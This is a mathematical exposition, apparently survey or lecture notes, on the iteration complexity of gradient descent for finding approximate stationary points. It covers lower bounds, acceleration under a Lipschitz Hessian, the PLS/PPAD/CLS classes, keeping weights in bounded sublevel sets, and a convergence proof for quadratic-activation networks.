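A function of one variable is also a function of n variables that ignores the other n − 1. The one-dimensional lower bounds therefore hold in every dimension, and no deterministic method that uses only gradients can beat the order 1/ε². Gradient descent with a fixed step size is one of these methods, so it is optimal among them. Backtracking line search falls outside this class because it also evaluates the loss, and only the high-dimensional chain limits it to the same order.

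The fast one-dimensional algorithms do not extend to two dimensions, because halving an interval depends on the order of points along a line. Hollender and Zampetakis proved that order 1/ε queries are necessary and sufficient in two dimensions when function values are available. Chewi and colleagues conjectured that randomised methods using only gradients need order 1/ε² queries even in two dimensions. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) refuted this in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* with an algorithm that needs order ε^(−4/3) queries, up to logarithmic factors.

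The method traps paths of steepest descent by surrounding the current point w₀ with a closed boundary on which the loss is above F(w₀) minus ε times the distance from w₀. While the gradient norm is at least ε, the loss falls by at least ε per unit of length along a path of steepest descent from w₀, so the path cannot cross the boundary. The loss also cannot fall forever, so the region inside must contain an approximate stationary point, and the algorithm continues with a smaller region. When only gradients are available, the algorithm estimates differences in loss by adding up gradients along lines, and random sampling reduces the computation needed.

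In n ≥ 3 dimensions, this method needs about ε^(−(n−1)) queries, which is no better than gradient descent. Nobody has settled what happens between these low dimensions and the very high dimensions of the chain. Chewi and colleagues asked whether a randomised method that uses function values and gradients needs 1/ε² queries even when n is of order log(1/ε). The lower bound that Zhou and colleagues cite requires n of order 1/ε⁴.

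### Faster rates when the Hessian changes slowly

Acceleration in high dimension needs a further assumption. The usual one is that the Hessian is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by a distance r changes the Hessian by at most L₂r in spectral norm. Under this assumption, if the loss curves downwards at rate α along some line through the current point, then moving a distance α/L₂ along that line, in a direction in which the loss does not initially rise, lowers the loss by at least α³/(3L₂²). A bound β on the Hessian alone gives no such guarantee, because the downward curvature could vanish immediately beyond the point.

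Carmon and colleagues turned this into a method called "convex until proven guilty", which Zhou (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, describes. It runs accelerated gradient descent, a version with momentum that is faster on convex functions. If the run violates what convexity would imply, the violation yields a way to lower the loss. The method takes order ε^(−7/4) log(1/ε) queries. Huan Li and Zhouchen Lin later removed the logarithm, which gives the order

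Δβ^(1/2)L₂^(1/4)ε^(−7/4).

This improves on βΔ/ε² by a factor of (β²/(L₂ε))^(1/4), ignoring constants. With β = L₂ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the factor is 10.

For several years it was unclear whether 7/4 was the best possible exponent. In their second paper, Carmon and colleagues proved a lower bound of order ε^(−12/7) for deterministic methods, which left a small gap. Dongruo Zhou closed the gap in June 2026 with a lower bound of order ε^(−7/4), using a construction found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proves the same bound for randomised methods. An automated research system running GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work for that paper.

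Their hard function is a sequence of about ΔL₂^(1/2)ε^(−3/2) quadratic problems, each of which stays partly hidden until the algorithm has made enough progress on the one before. The ratio of largest to smallest curvature in each problem is about β/√(L₂ε). Gradient methods need roughly the square root of this many queries to solve each problem, or β^(1/2)L₂^(−1/4)ε^(−1/4). Multiplying the number of problems by the queries per problem gives the rate of Li and Lin.

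Other assumptions lead to other exponents. The last column sets all constants and logarithms to 1:

| Assumption besides β and Δ | Each query returns | Order of queries | At ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Value and gradient | ε^(−2) | 100 million |
| Lipschitz Hessian | Value and gradient | ε^(−7/4) | 10 million |
| Lipschitz third derivatives | Value and gradient | ε^(−5/3), up to logarithms | 4.6 million |
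| Lipschitz Hessian | Gradient and Hessian | ε^(−3/2) | 1 million |
| Convexity | Value and gradient | ε^(−1), up to logarithms | 10,000 |

Hessian queries are rarely practical for networks. With 101,000 weights, the Hessian has about ten billion entries. Methods that estimate it from gradients need more queries as the number of weights, n, grows. One that Zhou and colleagues cite takes about n + n^(1/3)ε^(−3/2) queries, which at ε = 10⁻⁴ is fewer than ε^(−7/4) only when n is below roughly 1,000. Applying these counts to a network also requires a proof that L₂, like β, is not too large.

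### Many digits of accuracy in a fixed dimension

All of these bounds treat F as unknown. One can also give the algorithm a program that computes F and its gradient, in a fixed dimension such as two, and ask whether it can find an ε-stationary point in time polynomial in log(1/ε). Gradient descent does not meet this stricter standard.

This problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, because an ε-stationary point always exists and is easy to check. Complexity theorists classify such problems by the reason a solution must exist:

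- **PLS (polynomial local search).** There are 2ᵏ candidates, each with a score and a rule that leads to another candidate. The task is to find one from which the rule gives no improvement. One exists because scores cannot improve for ever.
- **PPAD.** There is a network of 2ᵏ nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. A path with a start must also have an end.
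- **CLS (continuous local search).** Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this class for problems that belong to both of the others and involve continuous functions.

In each case a short program describes the whole collection, so following the rule or the arrows may take exponentially many steps.

Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, studied gradient descent confined to a square, where it stops either at a small gradient or at an edge that blocks further descent. They proved that finding such a stopping point is as hard as any problem that belongs to both PPAD and PLS, and that the class CLS is the intersection of the two. Given one instance of a hardest problem in PPAD and one of a hardest problem in PLS, a fast algorithm for finding these stopping points could always be used to solve at least one of the two.

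The problem is harder without the edges, because on the square a point at the edge also counts as a solution if the descent direction there leads outside. In two dimensions, finding a solution takes order 1/√ε queries on the square and order 1/ε on the whole plane. Without the edges, the problem is one of the hardest in PLS, and Hollender and Zampetakis's result on time polynomial in log(1/ε) rests on this. The descent inequality places the problem in PLS, with the loss as the score to be lowered and a gradient step as the rule for moving to the next point.

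These results are consistent with the polynomial-time guarantee. Fearnley and colleagues note that their hardness proof needs exponentially small tolerances, and that for larger tolerances gradient descent solves the problem in polynomial time. The complexity classes present no obstacle at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 2⁻⁵⁰ the factor 1/ε² is about 10³⁰.

### Worst-case functions and training losses

The hard functions in these proofs need not resemble the training loss of any network. In the one-dimensional argument, Chewi and colleagues construct the function after they know which points the algorithm will query, whereas the data determine a training loss before training begins. The chain is flat in almost every direction until the algorithm has completed the earlier links, and there is no general reason for a network's loss to have this form.

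Gradient descent can be equally slow on an ordinary fixed function, though. Chewi and colleagues also ran it on a function with slope −ε over a distance of order 1/ε, after which the function turns upwards. At step size 1, each step covers a distance of ε, so crossing that stretch takes about 1/ε² steps. A training loss with a long plateau slightly steeper than ε would cause the same delay. A proof of a faster rate for a high-dimensional network must therefore use some property of its loss besides β and Δ, such as a Lipschitz Hessian or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

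## Keeping the weights in a region where the Hessian is bounded

The 2βΔ/ε² iteration count holds only if β bounds the Hessian along the whole path of gradient descent. Proving this for a neural network requires finding a region where the Hessian is bounded and showing that the weights stay inside it throughout training.

### Why network losses have no global β

The toy network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has no global β, and the curvature grows faster in deeper versions. With one weight in each of D layers, the loss is F(w) = ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)², and its second derivative with respect to w₁ is (w₂⋯w_D)². If every weight equals 10, this derivative is 100 for two layers, 10,000 for three and 10¹⁸ for ten.

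The Hessian can be unbounded even when the network's output function levels off. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Patel, Zhang and Tian, 2021) proves that, for some finite data sets, the loss of a small classifier with linear hidden neurons and a sigmoid output has no global β. It proves the same for a small recurrent network. Both results include weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the weights. Weight decay adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it cannot make an unbounded Hessian bounded.

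It would be enough to have a bound β on the Hessian over the region that gradient descent visits. But this is circular, because the region depends on the step size, the step size has to be small relative to β, and β depends on the region. Sun discusses two ways around this and finds a problem with each. One is to set each step size from the Hessian at the current weights, but the step sizes could then shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the usual proof fails. The other is to take β from a ball that contains the starting point, but in general the iterates may leave the ball.

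An example from *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (Patel and Berahas, 2022) shows that a Hessian bound on a ball may not control a step that leaves the ball. The function is 10(1 − w) for w ≤ 1 and 1/(10w − 9) − 1 for w > 1. It is linear between −1 and 1, so β = 0 there. A gradient step with step size 1 from w = 1 lands at w = 11, and the descent inequality with β = 0 would imply a decrease of at least 100. The function never goes below −1, and the actual decrease is about 0.99.

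### The sublevel-set induction

The starting sublevel set does not depend on the step size η. It is closed because F is continuous. If it is also bounded, the Hessian norm has a maximum β on it, and we can choose any η below 2/β.

The rest follows by induction. The starting point w₀ is in the set. If wₜ is in the set, the descent inequality gives F(wₜ₊₁) ≤ F(wₜ) ≤ F(w₀), so wₜ₊₁ is in the set too. The same β and η therefore work for the whole run, and the 2βΔ/ε² bound holds for η = 1/β.

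In their version of this induction, Gamarnik and colleagues apply Taylor's theorem at each iteration to conclude that the loss falls. This leaves out a step, because Taylor's theorem involves the Hessian at some unknown point between wₜ and wₜ₊₁, and β bounds the Hessian only inside the sublevel set. Even if both points are in the set, the segment between them may leave it. For example, some sublevel sets of the double well ¼(w² − 1)² consist of two separate intervals, one around each minimum.

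### The segment between two iterates

The missing step can be proved by contradiction. Let w be a point in the starting sublevel set, let g ≠ 0 be the gradient of F at w, and consider the loss F(w − sg) as s increases from 0 to η.

1. At s = 0 the loss changes at the rate −‖g‖², so it first falls below F(w).
2. Suppose the loss returns to F(w) at some s no larger than η, and let s* be the first such value. Up to s*, the loss is at most F(w), so this part of the segment lies in the sublevel set and the Hessian norm on it is at most β.
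3. The descent inequality therefore holds for a step of size s*: F(w − s*g) ≤ F(w) − s*(1 − βs*/2)‖g‖². Since s* is below 2/β, the right-hand side is strictly less than F(w). But F(w − s*g) equals F(w), which is a contradiction.

So the loss stays below F(w) up to s = η, the whole segment lies in the sublevel set, and the descent inequality holds for the full step. Gamarnik and colleagues limit the step size to 1/(2β), which is well below 2/β, so their conclusion stands.

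The argument works whenever the starting sublevel set is bounded. This is true from every starting point if the loss is coercive, meaning that it tends to infinity as the weights move away in any direction. The function (1 − w⁶)² is coercive. Sun sets an exercise to prove that gradient descent converges on this function with a step size based on a ball, and knew only proofs that rely on the function having a single variable. The segment argument solves the exercise and applies in any number of dimensions. From w₀ = 1.2, the loss is 3.94 and the sublevel set is the interval from −1.2 to 1.2. The second derivative there is at most 693, so any step size below 2/693, or about 0.0029, is safe. The bound on the number of iterations is about 5,500/ε².

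The value of β depends heavily on the starting point. With w₀ = 2, the same function has β = 134,208 and an initial gap of 3,969, so the bound is about 1.1 billion/ε².

Backtracking line search also keeps the iterates in the starting sublevel set, because every step it accepts lowers the loss. By the segment argument, the Armijo condition holds once the trial step is at most 2(1 − c)/β.

### Two weights with an unbounded sublevel set

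Many network losses are not coercive. In a linear network, multiplying one layer by 100 and dividing the next by 100 leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is the same at weights that are arbitrarily far away. The smallest example is the toy network with two weights:

F(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

At the starting point (2, 0) the loss is ½, and the starting sublevel set contains every point with 0 ≤ ab ≤ 2, including the whole zero-loss curve of points (t, 1/t). On this curve the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is t² + 1/t², which is about 10,000 at t = 100 and grows without bound as t increases. The plain sublevel-set argument therefore gives no finite β and no safe step size.

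Gradient descent does not wander along that curve, though, and the reason lies in the form of the update. Write r = ab − 1. A step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Squaring both, the terms in η are the same for a² and b², so they cancel in the difference:

new a² − b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

Each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². While the loss is at most ½, ab − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so this factor lies between 0 and 1 for any step size η up to 1, and the imbalance never rises above its initial value of 4.

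A bounded imbalance and a bounded product together bound the weights, because

(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)² ≤ 16 + 16 = 32.

The sum a² + b² is at most √32, or about 5.66. The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal. It is the sum of a matrix with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b² and a matrix with eigenvalues ±(ab − 1), so its spectral norm is at most a² + b² + |ab − 1|. This gives β ≤ 6.66.

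The segment argument also works in the smaller region where the loss is at most ½ and the imbalance is between 0 and 4. Each point on the segment is where a smaller step size would have landed, so the imbalance there is also between 0 and 4. The segment could leave the region only if the loss rose above its old value, which the contradiction above rules out. With Δ = ½ and η = 1/β, gradient descent needs at most about 6.7/ε² iterations.

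With η = 0.15, which is very close to 1/β, the run goes as follows:

| Step | a | b | Loss | a² − b² | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 4.000 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.300 | 0.08 | 3.910 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.018 | 0.420 | 0.012 | 3.896 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2.028 | 0.466 | 0.0015 | 3.894 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 2.033 | 0.491 | 0.000003 | 3.894 | 0.005 |

The gradient norm is below 0.01 after six steps, whereas the general bound allows about 67,000.

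### Balance between the layers of a linear network

The same cancellation happens in linear networks of any depth and width. Such a network computes W_D⋯W₂W₁x, where W_j is the weight matrix of layer j. For neighbouring layers, the counterpart of the imbalance is the matrix

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ.

Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, these differences never change. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) uses this invariance to prove that gradient trajectories of linear networks of any depth converge to stationary points.

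A network is balanced if all the differences are zero. In a balanced two-layer network, W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so the product W = W₂W₁ satisfies WᵀW = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)². The spectral norm of the product is therefore the square of the spectral norm of W₁. If the training inputs span the input space, a bounded loss keeps the product bounded, and balance then keeps each layer bounded too. Without balance, the product could be small even when both layers were huge, because W₂ could map the outputs of W₁ close to zero.

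With finite steps, the differences drift. In each step, the terms in η cancel as they did for two weights, and the remainder has norm at most η²‖∇F(w)‖². With η = 1/β, the squared gradient norms sum to at most 2βΔ over the whole run, so the total drift is at most 2ηΔ. In the two-weight run, this bound is 0.15, and the imbalance moved by 0.11.

That calculation is circular because it uses β, which exists only if the weights are bounded, and the drift was supposed to help prove that they are. Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, deal with this by induction, tracking the drift and the size of the weights together from step to step. Under conditions on the step sizes, they prove that the differences stay bounded, that the weights therefore stay bounded, and that gradient descent converges to a stationary point. Their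 result allows varying step sizes and hidden layers narrower than the input and output. They also note that the largest step size they allow does not shrink exponentially with depth.

This is a proof for linear networks only. A nonlinear activation function between the layers generally destroys the exact cancellation of the matrices.

### Penalties that keep the weights bounded

Weight decay bounds the weights in any network, linear or not. It replaces F by F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² for some λ > 0. Since F is never negative, every point in the starting sublevel set of the new loss satisfies

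‖w‖² ≤ 2 × (starting loss)/λ,

where the starting loss includes the penalty. The penalised loss still has no global β, but its sublevel sets are bounded, and the induction needs nothing more. Sun warns that the penalty required to bound the level sets may be impractical, for example a polynomial of degree 2D for the squared loss. For full gradients and small enough steps, ordinary weight decay is sufficient, because the falling loss does the rest.

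The drawback of the penalty is a large β. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.01, the penalised loss starts at 0.52, so a² + b² is at most 104 and the bound on β is about 105. The balance argument gave a bound of 6.7 without a penalty.

Weight decay also moves the stationary points. Where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, the gradient of F is −λw. Guaranteeing that its norm is at most ε requires λ of order ε², and the bound on ‖w‖² is then of order 1/ε². In the chain of D single weights, the second derivatives grow like ‖w‖ to the power 2D − 2, so β may be of order ε^(−2(D−1)) and the iteration count of order ε^(−2D), which is ε⁻⁴ for two layers and ε⁻²⁰ for ten. The count is polynomial in 1/ε for any fixed depth, but the exponent grows with the depth.

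Minibatches estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time, so the loss can rise from one step to the next and the sublevel-set argument no longer applies. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, report that proving boundedness for linear networks with the plain squared loss is very challenging and still open. They therefore add a penalty λ(½‖w‖²)ᵖ with an exponent p of at least the depth D, the kind of high-degree polynomial Sun had in mind. The gradient of the squared loss grows at most like ‖w‖²ᴰ⁻¹, while the gradient of the penalty, which pushes the weights towards zero, grows like ‖w‖²ᵖ⁻¹. If p > D, the penalty's gradient is larger once the weights are large enough, however small λ is. If p = D, λ has to exceed a threshold that depends on the data.

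Nguegnang and colleagues proved that, with this penalty, the weights stay bounded for suitable step sizes. If the step sizes also have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, the gradient of the penalised loss tends to zero with probability one. The permitted steps are very small, at most about 0.00003 for the three-layer network in their experiments with p = 5 and λ = 0.00001. In other runs, they used p = 2 and steps that started at 0.9. The weights stayed bounded even though these settings break the theorem's conditions, so the conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

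### Theorems that assume bounded weights

Many convergence theorems assume that the weights stay bounded rather than proving it. For example, Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) proved in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods in the training* that every bounded trajectory converges to a stationary point if the step sizes decay like n^(−ν), with 3/4 < ν ≤ 1. Their result covers gradient descent, Adam and ten other methods, on fully connected networks with analytic activation functions (those represented by a power series near every point).

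Their theorem also gives a convergence rate. After n steps, the loss differs from its limit by at most a constant divided by the sum of j^(−ν) for j from 1 to n. This bound at best shrinks slightly more slowly than n^(−1/4). The constant may depend on the trajectory, and the theorem gives no formula for it. It could be exponential in the size of the network, so the theorem does not guarantee polynomial-time convergence even when the weights are bounded.

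Sun calls boundedness a "posterior" assumption because one can check it only after running the algorithm. The weights in a finished run are always bounded, and one could measure the largest curvature along the path to confirm that the step size was small enough. This would certify that run, but one still could not predict how long the next run will take. For extremely wide networks, the assumption is unnecessary because there are proofs that the weights stay close to their initial values.

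### Losses on which gradient descent diverges

Gradient descent can still reach approximate stationary points when the weights are unbounded, if the Hessian is bounded everywhere. On e^(−w²), for example, gradient descent from any point except zero moves outwards forever, while the loss and its slope both tend to zero. Patel and Berahas studied what can happen when the Hessian is bounded only on bounded regions, as it is for networks with smooth activations. They considered step sizes η₀, η₁, η₂, … that are fixed in advance, tend to zero and have an infinite sum, such as ηₖ = 1/(k + 1).

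If the iterates stay bounded, the curvature on the region they occupy is also bounded, and the steps in such a schedule eventually become small relative to that bound. Patel and Berahas proved that the loss then converges and the gradient tends to zero. If the iterates do not stay bounded, neither outcome is guaranteed.

The proof uses a function of one variable built around the schedule. Let Sₖ be the sum of the first k step sizes, η₀, …, ηₖ₋₁, with S₀ = 0. The function has slope −1 at every Sₖ. Between Sₖ and Sₖ₊₁ it dips slightly, climbs, and turns down again just before the end, where it is ηₖ/2 higher than at the start. Gradient descent starts at w = 0, where the slope is −1, so it moves right by η₀ and lands exactly on S₁. The slope there is also −1, so the next step lands on S₂, and the pattern continues. The gradient is never evaluated on the climbs in between. For the schedule 1/(k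 + 1), the first iterates are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.83, with losses of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.92. After a million steps the weight is about 14.4 and the loss about 7.2, and both tend to infinity although the function never falls below −3/32.

The step size ηₖ shrinks, but the curvature grows at the same rate. The second derivative reaches 16/ηₖ between Sₖ and Sₖ₊₁, so the step size times the curvature reaches 16 at every step. The descent inequality requires this product to be less than 2.

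In one variant, the function climbs as before until the loss passes 1, falls in a straight line until the loss is below zero, then climbs past 2, and so on. The loss at the iterates swings between about zero and ever higher peaks, and the slope there is always −1. In a second variant, the slope at the iterates is −1/Sₖ₊₁ after the first few steps, so it tends to zero while the loss tends to infinity. With the schedule 1/(k + 1), gradient descent reaches an ε-stationary point for ε = 0.1 after about 12,000 steps, at a higher loss than it started with.

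For every schedule of the kind described, these constructions give a function on which gradient descent fails, but the function depends on the schedule, and the proof covers only the start at w = 0. The constructions also work against some adaptive rules. A deterministic rule that uses only gradients receives −1 at every step on the first function, so its steps can be computed in advance and the function built to match. AdaGrad, for instance, divides a base step size by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far. When every gradient is −1, its step sizes shrink like 1/√(k + 1), so they tend to zero and have an infinite sum.

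Step-size rules that force the loss to decrease avoid this problem. The first function is coercive, so its starting sublevel set is bounded. In the version built for the schedule 1/(k + 1), the Hessian bound β on that set is 16, and gradient descent from 0 converges to the bottom of the first dip with any constant step size below 1/8. Backtracking line search would reject the first step of size 1 because it raises the loss from 0 to 0.5.

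For linear networks with squared loss, the loss cannot have infinitely many ever sharper waves, because along any line it is a polynomial of degree at most 2D, with at most 2D − 1 turning points. But even without such waves, gradient descent with a shrinking step size can still diverge, because the gradient can grow much faster than the steps shrink. For example, the slope of (1 − w⁶)² at w = 2 is 24,192, so the schedule 1/(k + 1) takes the weight to −24,190 in one step and to about 10⁴⁹ in the next. The sublevel-set argument requires a step size below 2/134,208, or about 0.000015, from the start.

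## A complete proof for networks with quadratic activation

For networks whose activation function squares its input, the starting sublevel set is bounded without any penalty on the weights, and the polynomial-time guarantee holds in full. Gamarnik and colleagues also proved that the training loss at the ε-stationary point is small and that, with enough data, the network has learned the function behind the labels.

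### The model and the theorem

The network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m ≥ d neurons and no adjustable output weights. Row j of the m × d matrix W holds the weights of neuron j, and the output is the sum of the squared neuron inputs:

f(W; X) = Σⱼ⟨Wⱼ, X⟩² = ‖WX‖².

A second network of the same form, called the teacher, has fixed weights W* and supplies the labels Yᵢ = ‖W*Xᵢ‖². The training loss is

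F(W) = (1/N) Σᵢ (‖WXᵢ‖² − Yᵢ)²,

and its minimum is zero, at W = W* among other places. The teacher has full rank, so W*x = 0 only when x = 0.

Since ‖WX‖² = Xᵀ(WᵀW)X, the output is linear in the d × d matrix M = WᵀW. The loss is quadratic and convex in M, but it is a non-convex polynomial of degree four in W. Replacing W with QW, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, leaves M and the loss unchanged, so training can at best recover M* = W*ᵀW*, not W* itself.

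With one input, one neuron, a single example X = 1 and a teacher weight of 1, the loss is (w² − 1)², which is four times the double well from earlier. The minima at w = 1 and w = −1 give the same function. The stationary point between them, at w = 0, has a loss of 1, so a run cannot end there if its loss starts below 1 and never rises. The proof for matrices works the same way, with rank-deficient W (those with Wx = 0 for some nonzero x) in place of w = 0.

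The theorem assumes that the input coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, that they stay centred after a cut-off at ±d^(K₁), and that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The teacher satisfies ‖W*‖_F ≤ d^(K₂), where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The starting point must satisfy

F(W₀) < ½C₅σ_min(W*)⁴.

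Here σ_min(W*) is the smallest singular value of W*, which is the smallest factor by which W* stretches an input. The constant C₅ is the smaller of μ₄ − μ₂² and 2μ₂², where μ₂ and μ₄ are the second and fourth moments of an input coordinate after the cut-off. For standard normal inputs C₅ is very nearly 2, so the starting loss must be below about σ_min(W*)⁴. As before, β bounds the Hessian on the starting sublevel set, and the step size is below 1/(2β).

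With high probability over the data, if N is a large enough power of d, four things follow:

1. Every W in the starting sublevel set has ‖W‖_F ≤ d^(K₂+1), and β is polynomial in d.
2. Gradient descent finds an ε-stationary W of full rank in time polynomial in 1/ε and d, with F(W) ≤ 32εd^(4K₂+4)/σ_min(W*)².
3. If N is at least d^(18+8K₁/3), then WᵀW is also close to W*ᵀW*, and the error on new inputs is at most ε times a polynomial in d and 1/σ_min(W*).
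4. If gradient descent continues for ever, the training loss tends to zero.

### Low loss keeps the weights small

The average of the residuals ‖WXᵢ‖² − Yᵢ is at most their root mean square, which is √F(W). Once N is a large enough multiple of d, the average of ‖WXᵢ‖² also lies between ½μ₂‖W‖_F² and 1½μ₂‖W‖_F² for every W at once, because the average of the matrices XᵢXᵢᵀ is close to μ₂ times the identity. The same holds for the teacher. Putting these together gives

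‖W‖_F² ≤ 3‖W*‖_F² + 2√F(W)/μ₂.

For normal inputs and a loss below σ_min(W*)⁴, the right-hand side is at most 5‖W*‖_F². Gamarnik and colleagues weaken this to ‖W‖_F ≤ d^(K₂+1).

This works because each neuron adds a nonnegative amount to the output, so large weights produce large outputs that no other weights can cancel. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², by contrast, the loss is zero even for large a if b = 1/a.

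### The Hessian bound and the number of steps

To find the curvature in the direction of a matrix V with ‖V‖_F = 1, replace W by W + tV and differentiate the loss twice at t = 0. Each residual becomes ‖WXᵢ‖² − Yᵢ + 2t⟨WXᵢ, VXᵢ⟩ + t²‖VXᵢ‖², so the second derivative is

(1/N) Σᵢ [8⟨WXᵢ, VXᵢ⟩² + 4(‖WXᵢ‖² − Yᵢ)‖VXᵢ‖²].

In the one-weight example, this is 8w² + 4(w² − 1), the second derivative of (w² − 1)². The first term is never negative, so all downward curvature comes from examples where the network's output is too low.

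Let R be the length of the longest input. The first term is at most 8‖W‖_F²R⁴. The second is at most 4√F(W)R² in absolute value, because the average size of a residual is at most √F(W). Every W in the starting sublevel set therefore has a Hessian spectral norm of at most

8‖W‖_F²R⁴ + 4√F(W₀)R².

Combined with the bound on ‖W‖_F, this makes β polynomial in d. Because the sublevel set is bounded, the segment argument applies, so the loss falls at every step. The descent inequality then limits the number of steps to order βΔ/ε².

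Gamarnik and colleagues stop at "polynomial" and do not state the power of d. It is easy to calculate from their bounds for normal inputs and a teacher whose md weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1, with m proportional to d²:

| Quantity | Bound used | Order |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W*‖_F² | md | d³ |
| ‖W‖_F² on the sublevel set | a multiple of ‖W*‖_F² | d³ |
| R² | a multiple of d | d |
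| β | ‖W‖_F²R⁴ | d⁵ |
| Δ | ‖W*‖_F⁴ | d⁶ |
| Number of steps | βΔ/ε² | d¹¹/ε² |

The bound on Δ is loose because it uses only σ_min(W*)² ≤ ‖W*‖_F², but for this teacher σ_min(W*)² is close to m. An initialisation below the threshold therefore has Δ of order m² = d⁴, which reduces the count to d⁹/ε².

Most of the remaining power of d comes from the choice of units. The teacher's outputs are of order md, so a gradient norm of 0.01 is an extremely strict target. Dividing all weights by √m divides the loss by m² and the gradient by m^(3/2), which is of order d³. With ε in these new units, the iteration count is d³/ε². For d = 100, d³ is 10⁶, compared with 10²² for d¹¹.

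### The energy barrier

An ε-stationary point could still be a poor solution, as points near w = 0 are in the one-weight example. Gamarnik and colleagues rule out such points by showing that every rank-deficient W has a high loss, which they call an energy barrier.

Consider first the expected squared error on a new input, the generalisation error G(W). It depends only on the moments of the inputs and the matrix A = W*ᵀW* − WᵀW. For standard normal inputs,

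G(W) = (tr A)² + 2 tr(A²),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If W is rank-deficient, some vector x of length 1 has Wx = 0. Then xᵀAx = ‖W*x‖² ≥ σ_min(W*)², so A has an eigenvalue of at least σ_min(W*)² and tr(A²) is at least σ_min(W*)⁴. For normal inputs G(W) is therefore at least 2σ_min(W*)⁴, and for general inputs the factor 2 becomes the smaller of μ₄ − μ₂² and 2μ₂².

This bound is tight up to a constant. For two normal inputs and a teacher with W*ᵀW* equal to the identity, the barrier is at least 2 by this bound and at most 3 by a matching construction from Gamarnik and colleagues. The best rank-deficient network has WᵀW = (4/3)uuᵀ for some unit vector u, and its error is 8/3.

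The training loss is an average over N examples, so for one fixed W it is close to G(W) with high probability, but the barrier has to hold for all rank-deficient W at once. The proof therefore covers the possible matrices WᵀW with a fine net, applies the bound at each point, and shows that the loss changes little between neighbouring points. The net has roughly d^(Cd²) points for some constant C, so the probability of failure at each one must be extremely small. As stated, the theorem requires K₁ above 1 and N well above d^(4K₁+4K₂+4), which is about d¹⁴ for the random teacher. The starting condition includes a factor of ½ because the proof gives up half the barrier to sampling error.

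Gradient descent itself cannot repair a rank-deficient start. The gradient is

∇F(W) = 4WS, where S = (1/N) Σᵢ (‖WXᵢ‖² − Yᵢ)XᵢXᵢᵀ,

so each update multiplies W on the right by I − 4ηS. Multiplication by a matrix never raises the rank. A run that starts with rank d − 1 therefore stays above the barrier for ever, however long it lasts.

### From a small gradient to a small loss

Below the barrier, W has full rank, so WS = 0 only if S = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to M is 2S, and the loss is convex in M, so M minimises the loss when S = 0. This minimum is zero, so every full-rank stationary point has zero training loss, whatever the number of examples.

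For ε-stationary points, the proof needs W to be far enough from rank-deficient. If σ_min(W) were below ½σ_min(W*), A would have an eigenvalue above ¾σ_min(W*)², and G(W) would exceed 9/16 of C₅σ_min(W*)⁴. This is still more than the ½ in the starting condition, so the net argument shows that σ_min(W) ≥ ½σ_min(W*) at every point gradient descent visits. An ε-stationary point has ‖WS‖_F ≤ ε/4, and therefore

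‖S‖_F ≤ ε/(2σ_min(W*)).

The residuals are linear in M − M*, so the loss equals ⟨M − M*, S⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

F(W) ≤ ε‖M − M*‖_F/(2σ_min(W*)).

The weights are bounded, so ‖M − M*‖_F is at most 2d^(2K₂+2) and the loss is at most ε times a polynomial in d. The printed bound, 32εd^(4K₂+4)/σ_min(W*)², is larger because the paper's intermediate steps are looser.

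The same ingredients give a stronger conclusion than Gamarnik and colleagues state. Suppose the data are rich enough that F(W) ≥ α‖M − M*‖_F² for some α > 0. Inserting this into the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives F(W) ≤ ‖S‖_F²/α, and since ‖∇F(W)‖ ≥ 2σ_min(W*)‖S‖_F,

‖∇F(W)‖² ≥ 4ασ_min(W*)²F(W).

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with μ = 2ασ_min(W*)², and it holds at every iterate. With a fixed step size, each step therefore reduces the loss by at least a fixed fraction, so the number of steps grows as log(1/ε) and the 1/ε² bound is loose.

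### How many examples recover the teacher

Zero training loss means XᵢᵀMXᵢ = XᵢᵀM*Xᵢ for every example. These are N linear equations in the symmetric d × d matrix M, which has d(d+1)/2 independent entries. If the matrices XᵢXᵢᵀ span the space of symmetric matrices, the only solution is M = M*. For inputs with a continuous distribution, this happens with probability one as soon as N reaches d(d+1)/2. The result holds for any width of the trained network, so even a network with far more neurons than the teacher computes exactly the teacher's function once it fits these examples.

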